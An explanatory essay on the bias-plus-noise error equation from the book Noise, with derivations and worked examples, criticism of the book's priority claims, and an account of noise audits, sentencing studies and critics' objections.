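# The error equation: bias squared plus noise squared in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's Noise

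## What the error equation says and how it is derived

*Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* is a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Its subject is scatter among judgments that ought to agree, as when two doctors reach different diagnoses for one patient or two judges pass very different sentences for the same crime. The authors call this scatter noise. They set it beside bias, the tendency of a whole group of judgments to err in one direction, which psychologists had studied for decades and Kahneman more than most. Their case for giving noise the same attention starts from a short formula in the theory of measurement, which they call the error equation:

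mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Kahneman became interested in the subject while advising an insurance company around 2014, as he told Greenberg (2021) in *Beyond cognitive biases*. He had the idea of giving the same realistic cases to some fifty underwriters, the specialists who set premiums. Executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the real figure was about 50 percent. Kahneman was struck by the size of the gap and by the fact that nobody in the company had known about it. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he told Nesterak that the error equation was both "completely trivial" and "extremely important". It is trivial because every list of numbers satisfies it. Its importance depends on what one takes it to justify, and on one point the book takes it to justify too much.

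### Bias and noise on a shooting range

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain bias and noise with four teams at a shooting arcade. Each team has five members who share one rifle and fire one shot each. Team A's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Team B is biased, because its shots cluster just as tightly but away from the bull's-eye. Team C is noisy, because its shots are scattered widely, though roughly centred on the bull's-eye. Team D is both biased and noisy, with shots as scattered as Team C's but centred somewhere else. Team B's pattern suggests an explanation, perhaps a bent gunsight, and an onlooker could guess where a sixth shot would land. Team C's pattern shows that its members are poor shots, but it doesn't suggest why or help predict the next shot.

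For several numerical judgments of one case that has a true value, the error of each judgment is the judgment minus the true value. **Bias** is the average of the errors. **Noise** is the standard deviation of the judgments, which is the square root of their average squared distance from their own mean. **Mean squared error**, or MSE, is the average of the squared errors. Sibony stressed to McKinsey Quarterly that noise means *unwanted* variability. Nobody wants all film reviewers to agree, but if two doctors give one patient two different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong.

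"Bias" in the error equation is a statistical quantity. In psychology the word more often means a cognitive bias, a habit of mind such as overconfidence, which can contribute to either term of the equation. If everyone is overconfident to the same degree, the result is bias, but if the degree varies from person to person, some of the result is noise.

Whether an error counts as bias or noise also depends on which judgments one groups together. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss made this point about instruments in 1821, in a passage that Millet's *La méthode des moindres carrés* reproduces in French translation. Badly spaced marks on a measuring circle cause the same error every time an observer measures one angle, but errors that vary as if by chance across many different angles. Similarly, an underwriter who always prices 10 too high has a bias of 10 and no noise. If she is paired with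 a colleague who always prices 10 too low, the pair has no bias and a noise of 10. Kahneman told Greenberg that such differences, for example between severe and lenient judges, are one of several sources of noise in an organisation.

From the back of the targets, an onlooker sees the bullet holes but no bull's-eye. Teams A and B look equally good, and Teams C and D still look bad. This is because all judgments of one case share a single true value, so subtracting it from each of them shifts the whole set along the scale without changing the spread. The errors therefore have the same standard deviation as the judgments, and anyone can compute that without knowing the true value. Collins, in *Noise*, gives the example of a bathroom scale. People who don't know their own weight can't tell whether the scale reads four kilograms heavy, but they can step on it repeatedly and see whether the reading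 changes. Noise can therefore be measured even where the true value is learned late or never, so a company can audit its own noise.

### The derivation

Let *t* be the true value, *x*₁ to *xₙ* the judgments, and *eᵢ* = *xᵢ* − *t* the error of judgment *i*. The bias, *b*, is the average error.

Split each error into the bias and whatever is left over:

*eᵢ* = *b* + *dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* = *eᵢ* − *b*

The book takes this step on page 62, in a passage quoted by Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*. The authors call the leftover part the "noisy error"; it is positive when an error is larger than the bias and negative when it is smaller. Next, square both sides:

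*eᵢ*² = *b*² + 2*b* *dᵢ* + *dᵢ*²

Then average over all *n* judgments. The bias is the same in every line, so it comes through the averaging unchanged:

MSE = *b*² + 2*b* × (average of the *dᵢ*) + (average of the *dᵢ*²)

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Here the errors add up to *nb*, since *b* is their average, so the deviations add up to *nb* − *nb* = 0. The last term is the average squared deviation, or the square of the standard deviation, which is noise squared. Hence MSE = bias² + noise².

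The derivation does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or that the judges worked independently. It does require the standard deviation that divides by *n*. Many spreadsheets and statistics packages divide by *n* − 1 by default, and with that version the two sides of the equation do not quite match. Because the equation holds for any set of numbers, it cannot show how much bias and noise there is among underwriters, doctors or judges, which has to be measured.

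A single judgment can be correct because the two components of its error offset each other. If underwriters overprice a risk by 10 on average and one of them prices it 10 below that average, her premium is correct. Across a whole set of judgments, bias and noise cannot offset each other, because the equation adds their squares and squares are never negative. In this sense, *Noise* says on page 55 that errors "add up; they do not cancel out".

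Noise alone also sets a minimum for total error. Suppose two appraisers value the same house at $300,000 and $340,000. Their noise is $20,000. Whatever the house is worth, the square root of their MSE can't be lower than $20,000, and it equals $20,000 only if the true value is midway between the two appraisals. Noise doesn't set a maximum, because bias can be any size. In the book's shooting example, Team B's shots are tightly clustered but off target, and someone looking at the back of the target can see the clustering but not the bias.

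Pooling different cases can make bias look like noise. If underwriters agree perfectly with one another, but overprice every small risk by 10 and underprice every large one by 10, then with equal numbers of each, the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. Applied to the pooled errors, the equation would show no bias and a good deal of noise, although the underwriters are biased in every case and there is no noise. An organisation can avoid this by applying the equation to each case separately and then averaging the results, so that the bias term becomes the average of the squared biases.

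### Why the errors are squared

Squaring the errors removes their signs, so an overestimate of 20 and an underestimate of 20 don't average out to zero. Absolute values would do that too, but squaring also gives large errors disproportionate weight, so that an error of 20 counts four times as much as an error of 10. Squaring also fits the practice of taking averages. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre showed that the number with the smallest total squared distance from a set of measurements is their arithmetic mean. This result follows from the error equation. If the measurements are fixed and the supposed true value varies, the total squared error is smallest when the bias is zero, which is when the supposed true value equals the mean.

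Legendre published this method of least squares in 1805, and Gauss replied that he had been using it since 1795, which began a quarrel over priority that *Carl Friedrich Gauss* documents. In his final justification of the method in 1823, Gauss measured precision by the variance (noise squared, in the book's vocabulary). *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares* (Sheynin, 2014) reports that Gauss left out systematic errors and promised a separate study of them, but never wrote it. Kahneman complains about the opposite problem, the neglect of noise.

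Gauss defended squaring errors mainly as the simplest choice. *The Method of Least Squares*, a survey of the historical proofs, records the complaint that he assumed what he needed to prove, namely that the importance of an error grows as its square.

Suppose four judgments of one case have errors of 0, 0, 20 and 20. The average error, which is the bias, is 10. The deviations from that average are −10, −10, 10 and 10. Each deviation squared is 100, so noise squared is 100 and noise is 10. The equation gives a mean squared error (MSE) of 100 + 100 = 200, which matches the direct calculation: (0 + 0 + 400 + 400) / 4 = 200. Halving the noise by pulling every judgment halfway towards the group's mean would reduce the MSE to 125, as would halving the bias by lowering every judgment by 5.

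| | Errors | Bias | Noise | MSE | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Noise halved | 5, 5, 15, 15 | 10 | 5 | 125 | 10 |
| Bias halved | −5, −5, 15, 15 | 5 | 10 | 125 | 10 |

Either improvement lowers the MSE from 200 to 125. This is the book's point in its most persuasive form, because closer agreement brings the same gain as being closer to the truth on average. Yet both improvements spoil the two judgments that were exactly right, and the absolute error in the last column does not fall. Someone who thinks an error of 20 is just twice as bad as an error of 10 has no reason to prefer the second or third row to the first. With other numbers, absolute error often falls when noise does. But the exact split into bias² and noise² is specific to squared error, so any argument that relies on the split applies only to squared error.

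### Does a cut in noise always help as much as a cut in bias?

The book makes its strongest claim for the equation on pages 55 and 56, which Hai-Jew quotes. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that reducing noise always has the same impact on overall error as reducing bias "by the same amount", and conclude that measuring and reducing noise deserve "the same high priority" as measuring and reducing bias.

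Whether the claim is true depends on what "amount" measures. If it means an amount of bias² or noise², the claim is true but obvious, because taking 10 off either of two terms in a sum lowers the sum by 10. A figure in the book's fifth chapter, which Nesterak reproduces, gives this reading some support. It shows bias² and noise² as the areas of two squares and MSE as the area of a third, equal to the other two together. But people measure bias and noise in the units of the judgment, such as dollars of premium or months in prison. A manager who reports that noise has fallen by $2,000 means that the standard deviation has fallen by that much.

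In those units the claim is true only when bias and noise are equal. Write *b* for the size of the bias and *s* for noise. Cutting noise by *c* lowers the MSE by *s*² − (*s* − *c*)² = 2*sc* − *c*². Cutting bias by *c* lowers it by 2*bc* − *c*², which is 2*c*(*b* − *s*) more. This difference is zero when bias and noise are equal and grows in size with the gap between them. It doesn't show up in the example with errors of 0, 0, 20 and 20, because bias and noise are both 10 there.

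Suppose instead that bias is 10 and noise is 4.

| Change | Bias | Noise | MSE | Fall in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 116 | – |
| 2 off noise | 10 | 2 | 104 | 12 |
| 2 off bias | 8 | 4 | 80 | 36 |
| All noise removed | 10 | 0 | 100 | 16 |

The cut in bias lowers the MSE three times as much as the same cut in noise. Even perfect agreement among the judges would bring the MSE down only to 100, and taking about 0.84 off the bias would do the same. The gap is wider still when each is halved, since halving the bias lowers the MSE by 75, compared with 12 for halving the noise.

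The equation does not give bias more weight in general, since all of these figures swap if noise is 10 and bias is 4. Kahneman's wording in interviews is safer than the book's. He told Greenberg that the two kinds of error are "in principle" equally important, and told Shah that they contribute to total error "on the same basis". Both statements are correct, because swapping the values of bias and noise does not change the MSE. Even so, the next unit of effort can reduce the MSE much more if it is directed at one rather than the other.

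A small cut in bias or noise lowers the MSE by about twice that quantity's current size, multiplied by the size of the cut, so the same cut does more when made to the larger of the two. If bias is 10, noise is 4, and a one-unit cut in either costs the same, an organisation should reduce only bias until it reaches 4, then divide its spending between the two. If the costs differ, a small cut in noise from the same starting figures is better value when it costs less than two-fifths as much as an equal cut in bias.

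Whether to reduce bias or noise first depends on how large each term is and what it costs to reduce, and neither can be found from the equation alone. The spread of the judgments doesn't show whether bias is the larger term either, because that requires a true value or at least a good estimate of one. Kahneman said in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Cowen, 2018) that it was hard to say whether there was more noise or more bias. By the time the book came out, he told Nesterak he suspected that in many situations noise was significantly the worse source of error. Where he is right, giving the two "the same high priority" understates the case for reducing noise, because cutting noise by one unit would reduce overall error more than cutting bias by one unit.

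## When less noise does not mean better judgment

These calculations depend on four assumptions: that each case has a true value, that squared error measures the harm a wrong judgment does, that nobody wants the scatter, and that an organisation can reduce noise without changing bias. Critics of the book have questioned the first three, and research on random error in the mind casts doubt on the fourth. The algebra still holds, but some of these objections undermine conclusions that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein draw from it.

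### Judgments with no true value

In Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), Michael Blastland quotes the book's own concession that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments". These are judgments with no agreed true value, such as prison sentences, which are one of the book's leading examples. Without a true value, there are no errors to average, and so no bias or MSE. An auditor can still measure noise from the spread of the sentences, but nobody can infer from the equation that more uniform sentences would be more accurate.

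Disagreement between two judges shows that at least one of them has made an error only if there is a single right answer. Suppose that any sentence from two to four years is defensible for a particular offence. Judges who give two, three and four years have then made no mistake, and getting them all to give three would not correct any error. The defendant sentenced to four years still has a grievance, because someone who did the same thing will be out two years earlier only because a different judge heard the case.

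That grievance is the best reply to Blastland, and he himself accepts that varied sentencing would still be unfair. Sunstein put the point in terms of luck on a University of Chicago podcast, saying that people should not gain or lose just because of who decides their case. It is a good argument, but it is separate from the error equation because it needs neither a true value nor squared errors. It also supports a narrower conclusion, that sentences should be uniform, without showing how severe they should be. A court in which every judge gives ten years for shoplifting treats like cases alike.

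Research on juries shows that noise can be measured without knowing the true value. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) describes studies in which he, Kahneman and others asked thousands of people to rate wrongdoing in personal injury cases on short numerical scales. The ratings of one group of six predicted those of other groups well, and rich and poor, young and old, and black and white respondents largely agreed. But their dollar awards varied widely. A group that rated the defendant's conduct a four might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

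Sunstein attributes the scatter to the dollar scale. It starts at zero and has no upper limit, and nobody had told the respondents how much money matched a given degree of wrongdoing, so each of them picked a reference point more or less arbitrarily. The same thing happens when people rate the brightness of lights, and they agree much better once the experimenter supplies a reference point. A legal system could try this with damages without knowing the correct award for any case. But whoever chose the reference point would also set the general level of awards, and the error equation doesn't help with that choice.

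### Errors that cost more in one direction

Premiums and maximum loads do have true values, even if people learn them late. The problem here is that MSE squares the errors, so it treats an overestimate of 20 and an underestimate of 20 as equally bad. Blastland quotes the book's admission that the costs of errors "would rarely be symmetrical". In the book's example, if engineers at an elevator company underestimate the maximum load, the company wastes money, but if they overestimate it, people may die.

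Suppose that four engineers estimate the maximum load of one elevator with errors of 0, 0, 20 and 20, as in the earlier example, and that any overestimate of more than 5 causes a disaster.

| | Errors | MSE | Disastrous judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 20, 20 | 200 | 2 of 4 |
| All noise removed | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 4 of 4 |
| Original, less a margin of 15 | −15, −15, 5, 5 | 125 | 0 of 4 |
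| Noise removed, less a margin of 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 0 of 4 |

Removing all the noise halves the MSE but doubles the number of disasters. The equation gives the right MSE in every row, but it would be a mistake to use MSE as the measure of harm. Removing noise can also prevent disasters. If disaster began at an overestimate of 15 instead of 5, removing the noise would cut the share of disastrous judgments from half to none.

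Unequal costs alone don't produce the bad result. Suppose each unit of overestimate costs $10 and each unit of underestimate costs $1. The original errors then cost $100 on average, and so do four errors of 10. Errors of −10, −10, 10 and 10 cost $55 on average, and moving everyone to the group's average reduces that to zero. In general, moving everyone to the average can't raise the average cost as long as each further unit of error costs at least as much as the one before. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality.) The elevator example doesn't meet that condition, because an error of 6 is already a disaster and an error of 20 is no worse. Bankruptcy works the same way, and Blastland worries that an insurer whose underwriters all converge on a wrong price might go out of business.

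The best reply is to separate estimating from deciding. Engineers should first estimate the load as accurately as they can, then rate the elevator well below that estimate. Noise increases the margin they need. In the noisy group, a margin of 15 is needed to make the worst judgments safe, which leaves the ratings of the two engineers who were exactly right 15 too low. Without the noise, a margin of 5 is enough for everyone.

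This works only if somebody suspects the bias. Four engineers who agree on a figure that is 10 too high see no scatter in their estimates, and they may well decide that they need no margin. Kahneman told Cowen that when people pool opinions that share a bias, they become much more confident in the biased view because others hold it too. So a fall in MSE is worth less when errors of the same size do unequal harm, and where the harm rises sharply past a threshold, an organisation should look for bias before it presses for agreement.

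### Variation that people want

The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to the word "noise" and prefers "variation". In a postscript to his blog post *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all*, he remarks that different voters choose different candidates given the same facts, and that this troubles nobody. He resists the suggestion that variation among judges is a liability.

One of his readers gave the obvious answer in the comments. Voters have legitimately different preferences, and an election exists to add them up, but judges are supposed to apply the law without bringing in their personal views. This seems right, at least in sentencing. Another commenter, a lawyer, added that the same thing rarely happens twice and that justice may require treating each case on its merits. That is a reason to take care in deciding which cases are alike, but it doesn't justify different sentences for the same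 case.

The dispute stems from different definitions of noise. In a later comment on the same post, Gelman reserves the word for variation that nobody can explain or predict. An observer can use a judge's record to help predict the judge's next sentence, so Gelman does not consider the differences between harsh and lenient judges pure noise. Kahneman does count them as noise, because he defines the term by what an organisation wants. He told Nesterak that he and his co-authors mainly have in mind organisations that mean to speak with one voice. The definition excludes creative work and teams of specialists who each judge a different part of a problem.

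Kahneman's definition suits his purpose better, because a defendant who draws a harsh judge is no better off if a statistician could have predicted the sentence. But if noise is unwanted by definition, the claim that noise is bad is trivially true, and we still have to work out how much of the measured scatter is unwanted. A standard deviation can't show this, because it includes the differences an organisation values along with the ones it doesn't, so someone has to separate the two first.

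Kahneman conceded a further exception when Cowen asked whether noise was ever useful. He replied that it was very useful where a selection process follows, as in evolution, but that without selection it was "just a cost". Selection makes the best judgment matter rather than the average one. In the example of the four errors, an organisation that can test the judgments afterwards and keep the best one gets an error of 0 from the original group, but at best 10 from the group that agrees perfectly. This exception applies only if the organisation can tell which judgment is best before it acts. A company that can try out several product designs on customers meets that condition, but a hospital patient with one doctor or a defendant with one judge does not.

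### Random error that turns into bias

Kahneman also told Cowen that noise and bias are "independent sources of error". They are separate terms in the equation, and neither affects the other, but they could still share a cause. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) describes how purely random mistakes could produce several of the biases that Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous.

They suppose that people estimate a probability by counting episodes in memory. Each episode carries a mark, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and there is a small chance *d* of misreading any mark. If the true proportion of 1s is *P*, the average estimate is

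*P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)*d* = *P* + *d*(1 − 2*P*)

Suppose a person remembers 100 days, 5 of them rainy, with each rainy day marked 1 and each dry day marked 0. If she has a 10 percent chance of misreading each mark, on average she misses half a rainy day and counts 9.5 dry days as rainy, so she puts the chance of rain at 14 percent instead of 5. If 95 of the days had been rainy, her average estimate would have been 86 percent. Misreading a 0 raises the estimate and misreading a 1 lowers it, so the mistakes cancel on average only when half the days are rainy. When an event is rare, there are far more 0s to misread, and the estimate tends to be too high.

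The result is a tendency to keep probability estimates away from 0 and 1, which psychologists call conservatism. The same mechanism accounts for subadditivity, in which people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole. For example, if an event with a probability of 30 percent is split into three exclusive parts of 10 percent each, and *d* is 0.1, the average estimate is 18 percent for each part, or 54 percent in all, against 34 percent for the whole. In general, the excess is (*n* − 1)*d* for *n* parts. When exactly one of two possibilities must happen, the average estimates add up to 100 percent, which experimenters have also found.

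The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student, and many judged her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Costello and Watts can explain this without a bias in the average estimate. If the two average estimates are close, random variation will sometimes make the estimate for the conjunction higher. In their simple model this can happen at most half the time, but more than 80 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants made the mistake. Costello and Watts attribute the difference to confounding factors in the original experiment, and cite better-controlled studies with rates between 10 and 50 percent.

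Their own test adds a person's estimates for A and for B, then subtracts the estimates for "A and B" and "A or B". Under probability theory, the result must be zero. Random misreading still leaves the average at zero, because two of the distortions are added and two are subtracted, so they cancel. In two experiments, the results were close to zero even though the separate estimates were biased. That is hard to explain if people use rules of thumb that ignore probability theory. But the model covers only simple probabilities and leaves many other known biases unexplained.

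The woman with 100 remembered days has a bias of 9 percentage points and, by Costello and Watts's formula for the variance, noise of 3 points, so the error equation gives an MSE of 81 + 9 = 90. Nine-tenths of this counts as bias, although its only cause is random misreading. Averaging the estimates of many people like her would remove the noise and leave an MSE of 81. Halving the rate of misreading would reduce the MSE from 90 to 25, because bias and noise would both fall. The equation holds throughout, but the sizes of its two terms don't show which causes to address, and Kahneman's claim of independence is too strong.

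*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that randomness is part of how the mind works. It cites the book as an example of the opposite view, that noise is an enemy. Much of its evidence comes from people who face the same problem more than once. In one experiment it describes, participants combined several visual cues and completed identical trials repeatedly. Almost all of the departures from ideal answers arose during inference rather than from poor eyesight or slips in responding. About two-thirds of those departures were random, and the rest came from reasoning wrongly in the same way each time.

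Their explanation is that the mind samples a few possibilities because it can't work out the probability of every one. It starts with one hypothesis (that animal is a cheetah), makes a small random change (it's a leopard), and keeps or drops the new hypothesis depending on how likely it is. If the mind always moved to the likelier neighbouring hypothesis, it could get stuck on a mediocre one, and random moves help it escape. Sampling also lets people add up possibilities that matter only together. A driver who meets a flock of geese on the road is unlikely to hit any particular goose, but should stop because the small chances of hitting each one add up.

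If this is right, removing all the randomness from thinking would damage it. But that doesn't show that organisations should tolerate noise. Sanborn and colleagues accept that too much noise is harmful in driving or surgery. They are also writing about variation within one person, which the book calls occasion noise, while Kahneman told Nesterak that he was mainly interested in differences between people. A doctor may need to run through several diagnoses at random before settling on one, but her patient gains nothing if another doctor settles on a different one.

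### Paying for less noise with more bias

Any attempt to reduce noise can add enough bias to make judgments worse, as can happen when people estimate a probability from a small sample of memories. Someone who remembers two days, both of them rainy, shouldn't conclude that rain is certain. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that the mind corrects for small samples by adding a few imaginary observations. With one imaginary rainy day and one dry day, the estimate drops from 100 percent to 75. This correction biases estimates towards 50 percent, but it also makes them vary less from sample to sample. If the true chance of rain is 70 percent, the correction cuts the MSE of estimates from two remembered days by about two-thirds. If the true chance is 95 percent, the added bias outweighs the reduction in noise and the MSE more than doubles.

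Methods that reduce one component of error tend to increase the other, a problem statisticians call the bias–variance dilemma. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives prediction error as bias² + variance + noise. Its "variance" is the scatter among predictions based on different samples of data, which corresponds to noise squared in Kahneman's error equation. Its "noise" is randomness in the data that no method can remove.

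They illustrate the dilemma by fitting curves to temperatures. In one exercise, they invented a location whose true yearly temperature pattern was a cubic curve, then fitted curves of varying complexity to samples of 30 error-prone readings. A quadratic curve was biased because it is too simple to match a cubic. A curve of degree ten had no bias, but it predicted worse than the quadratic because it followed the random variation in each sample.

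A fixed rule is the extreme case. It does not depend on the sample, so it has no variance, and its accuracy depends on how large its bias is. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, report a comparison between an elaborate statistical model and a simple cutoff for predicting which customers would stay active. The cutoff, suggested by experienced managers, classified customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months. It was right 83 percent of the time for a clothing retailer, against 75 percent for the model. It was also more accurate for an airline, by 77 percent to 74, and the two tied at 77 percent for a music seller.

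So the dilemma is not a reason to leave noise alone. Six years before *Noise* came out, Brighton and Gigerenzer complained that researchers worry about bias and neglect variance, which is close to Kahneman's complaint. But because of the dilemma, an organisation can't assume that bias will stay the same when noise falls. If it replaces its judges with a fixed rule, it should compare the rule's squared bias with the judges' total MSE. If the judges have a bias of 4 and noise of 10, their MSE is 116, and a rule with no noise is an improvement as long as its bias is below about 10.8. If they have a bias of 10 and noise of 4, the limit is the same, but it is only slightly above the judges' existing bias.

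Discussion that produces agreement can also shift the average judgment. In a study of about 3,000 people that Sunstein describes, respondents first chose an award privately and then deliberated in groups until they were unanimous. In the case of a man who nearly drowned on a badly built yacht, the median award was $450,000 before discussion and $1,000,000 after it. In 27 percent of cases, the group's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had started with. Since there is no true award, nobody can say whether the shift was a bias. Underwriters who agreed on a premium through discussion could check it for bias, but only after the claims came in.

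## Noise audits and decision hygiene in organisations

An insurer can measure how much its underwriters disagree by giving several of them the same file and comparing their answers. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit, and the insurer can do it without waiting for claims.

### Running an audit

The cases in a noise audit have to resemble everyday work. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman explains that for the insurance audit that first drew him to the subject, the company wrote routine files about financial firms that wanted cover against fraud. Participants also have to work alone. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that if the boss announces her inflation forecast first, her colleagues drift towards it, and the disagreement disappears before anyone can measure it.

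Executives then estimate how far apart two of their professionals' judgments will be. This stops them from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result, though the estimate is not used in the calculation.

The auditor calculates the actual figure by dividing the difference between each pair of judgments by the pair's average. In Collins's example, prices of $200 and $400 differ by $200 and average $300, so the difference is about 67 percent. In the insurance audit, the median difference was 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives both figures, along with the 10 percent that 828 executives expected. The underwriters disagreed more than five times as much as expected.

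These figures may differ from those in the 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman, Rosenfield, Gandhi and Blaser. According to Collins, that article covers ten decisions at two financial firms and averages the differences over all pairs, whereas the book gives a median. The two measures can differ widely. If four underwriters quote $10,000 and a fifth quotes $20,000, six of the ten pairs agree exactly and four differ by 67 percent, so the median difference is zero and the average is 27 percent. The error equation uses a third measure of noise, the standard deviation, which is $4,000 in this example.

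Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly about another audit, in which an investment firm asked its analysts to value one company from the same financial statements. On average, two analysts' valuations differed by 44 percent. Kahneman added that executives usually want to act on such results, but that nothing happens unless somebody puts a lot of energy into it.

### Level noise and pattern noise

In 1974, researchers sent federal judges reports on 20 real cases and asked what sentences they would impose. In one case, the harshest and most lenient answers were more than 17 years apart. The U.S. Sentencing Commission notes that a few judges were consistently severe or lenient, but considers it more important that judges ranked crimes differently, with some going easy on drug traffickers and hard on white-collar offenders, and others doing the reverse. Consistent severity produces level noise, and different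 reactions to particular cases produce pattern noise.

Two judges and two cases are enough to separate them. The sentences are in years.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Judge B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Case average | 5 | 7 | 6 |

In case 1, both judges are 1 year from the case average, and in case 2 both are 3 years from it. System noise squared is the average of the squared distances, (1 + 1 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 5. Judge A's own average is 2 years above the overall average of 6 and Judge B's is 2 years below it, so level noise squared is 4. If the judges differed only in severity, A would give 7 and 9 years, and B would give 3 and 5. Each of the four real sentences is 1 year away from that, so pattern noise squared is 1. In general, as Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, write for an audience of cancer specialists:

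system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Like the error equation, the split is exact because what is left after subtracting a judge's average severity adds up to zero. If A took 2 years off every sentence and B added 2, system noise squared would fall from 5 to 1, but no general instruction to be harsher or more lenient could remove the remaining 1.

For sentencing, the book relies on *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981). Interviewers visited 264 active federal judges in late 1979 and asked them to sentence 16 imaginary offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters. Each case consisted of seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record. The analysis covers 208 judges, whose average prison term was seven years. The Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book puts the difference between two randomly chosen judges' sentences at 3.5 years.

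Differences between the cases accounted for 45 percent of the variance in prison terms, and differences in the judges' overall severity for 21 percent. The remaining 34 percent came from interactions, mostly judges giving different weight to the same fact. Interactions that Clancy and colleagues could tie to a single fact accounted for 22.8 percent of the total variance. Pattern noise squared was therefore between 22.8 and 34 percent of the variance, at least slightly more than level noise squared. Their figures imply level noise of about 2.7 years and pattern noise of between 2.8 and 3.4 years.

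Much of the pattern noise had identifiable sources. Judges disagreed most about how seriously to take robbery compared with fraud. They also disagreed about what the same offender's sentence should achieve, and in half the cases those who wanted to keep him off the streets gave significantly longer terms. Fines were far noisier than prison terms. The facts of the case accounted for only 4 percent of the variance in fines.

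### Why occasion noise needs a second test

Judge A's ten-year sentence in case 2 might reflect her settled view of that kind of crime, or she might have been in a bad mood that morning. An auditor can't tell which unless she judges the same case again, preferably without recognising it.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, tested whether 72 examiners would repeat their own decisions. Each had compared about 100 pairs of prints in an earlier test and decided whether the two prints came from the same finger, came from different fingers, or did not allow a conclusion. Seven months later they received 25 of the same pairs, without being told that these were repeats. They repeated 89 percent of their matches and 90 percent of their exclusions, and most of the changed decisions became inconclusive.

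When the prints came from different people, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70 percent as often as they disagreed with one another. If an exclusion counts as 1 and any other decision as 0, the chance that two independent decisions differ is twice their variance. Occasion noise squared was therefore about 70 percent of system noise squared.

That proportion is high, given that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein expect occasion noise to be a small share of the total in most settings. However, Ulery and colleagues chose difficult comparisons, and most of the inconsistency was over whether a borderline print contained enough information, so an insurer couldn't assume the same proportion for premiums.

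### What an audit leaves out

If every underwriter in the insurance audit had doubled their premiums, the median difference between underwriters would still have been 55 percent, so even a difference that large doesn't show that noise exceeds bias.

The percentages also depend on which cases are used. Clancy and colleagues deliberately chose extremes, such as no criminal record versus a dozen arrests. This increases the variance between cases and makes the judges' share look smaller than it would among more similar offenders.

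Written cases may also differ from real ones. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that judges might have agreed more if they had known more than seven facts, but cite research suggesting that people who sentence offenders rarely use more than about five. They treat their figures as signs of disagreement rather than precise measures of disparity in real sentences. Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, expects audits to be harder in courts than in insurance because similar crimes are harder to identify than similar insurance applications. An imaginary case avoids this matching problem but leaves out most of what a real trial contains.

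### Criticisms of the book's evidence

Andrew Gelman's sharpest criticism in *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all* is of the book's claim that "wherever there is causality, there is correlation". He credits the economist Rachael Meager with a counterexample. A driver who presses the accelerator harder on a hill, just enough to keep a steady speed, is affecting the speed, but someone who recorded the pedal and the speedometer would find no correlation. Similarly, a measure that reduces crime can look useless if governments mostly adopt it when crime is high.

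Kahneman replied in the comments that he had written the sentence and that it had been taken out of context. The passage discusses a competition in which more than 100 teams tried to predict what would happen to a sample of fragile families. The best model explained less than 5 percent of the variance in evictions, and the book concludes that the data did not include the main causes. Kahneman stood by that conclusion and called his sentence "admittedly vague but generally correct". Gelman answered that the result shows only that the predictions were poor, and that eviction is especially hard to predict when every family in the sample is fragile.

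Kahneman then suggested replacing "correlation" with "prediction", so that causation would imply prediction. Gelman rejected this as well. Meager's driver is a counterexample to both versions, because knowing the position of the pedal doesn't help anyone predict the speed. The mistake is harmless in an audit, since everyone judges the same case and nobody needs a correlation to see that the answers differ. But it could lead a researcher looking for the causes of noise to rule one out because it shows no correlation.

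Gelman also objected to Sunstein's remark in an interview that the authors thought they had "discovered a new continent". The book's index doesn't mention W. E. Deming, a leading figure in industrial quality control, or Fischer Black, who wrote about noise in financial markets. Gelman accepted that a popular book might reach people who would never read either, and admitted that he was reacting to a title, one error and an interview. He has a good case on novelty, because Clancy and colleagues had separated judges' overall severity from their reactions to particular facts 40 years earlier.

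Gaurav Sood makes a more damaging complaint, which Gelman summarises in *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al* (2022). Sood considers the subject important and the book's approach interesting, but thinks its recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of research that is often weak. One example is a study in which diners' choices depended on whether the menu showed calories to the left or right of the dish. Gelman adds that behavioural research also depends on human judgment, so Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein should have worried about noise in their sources.

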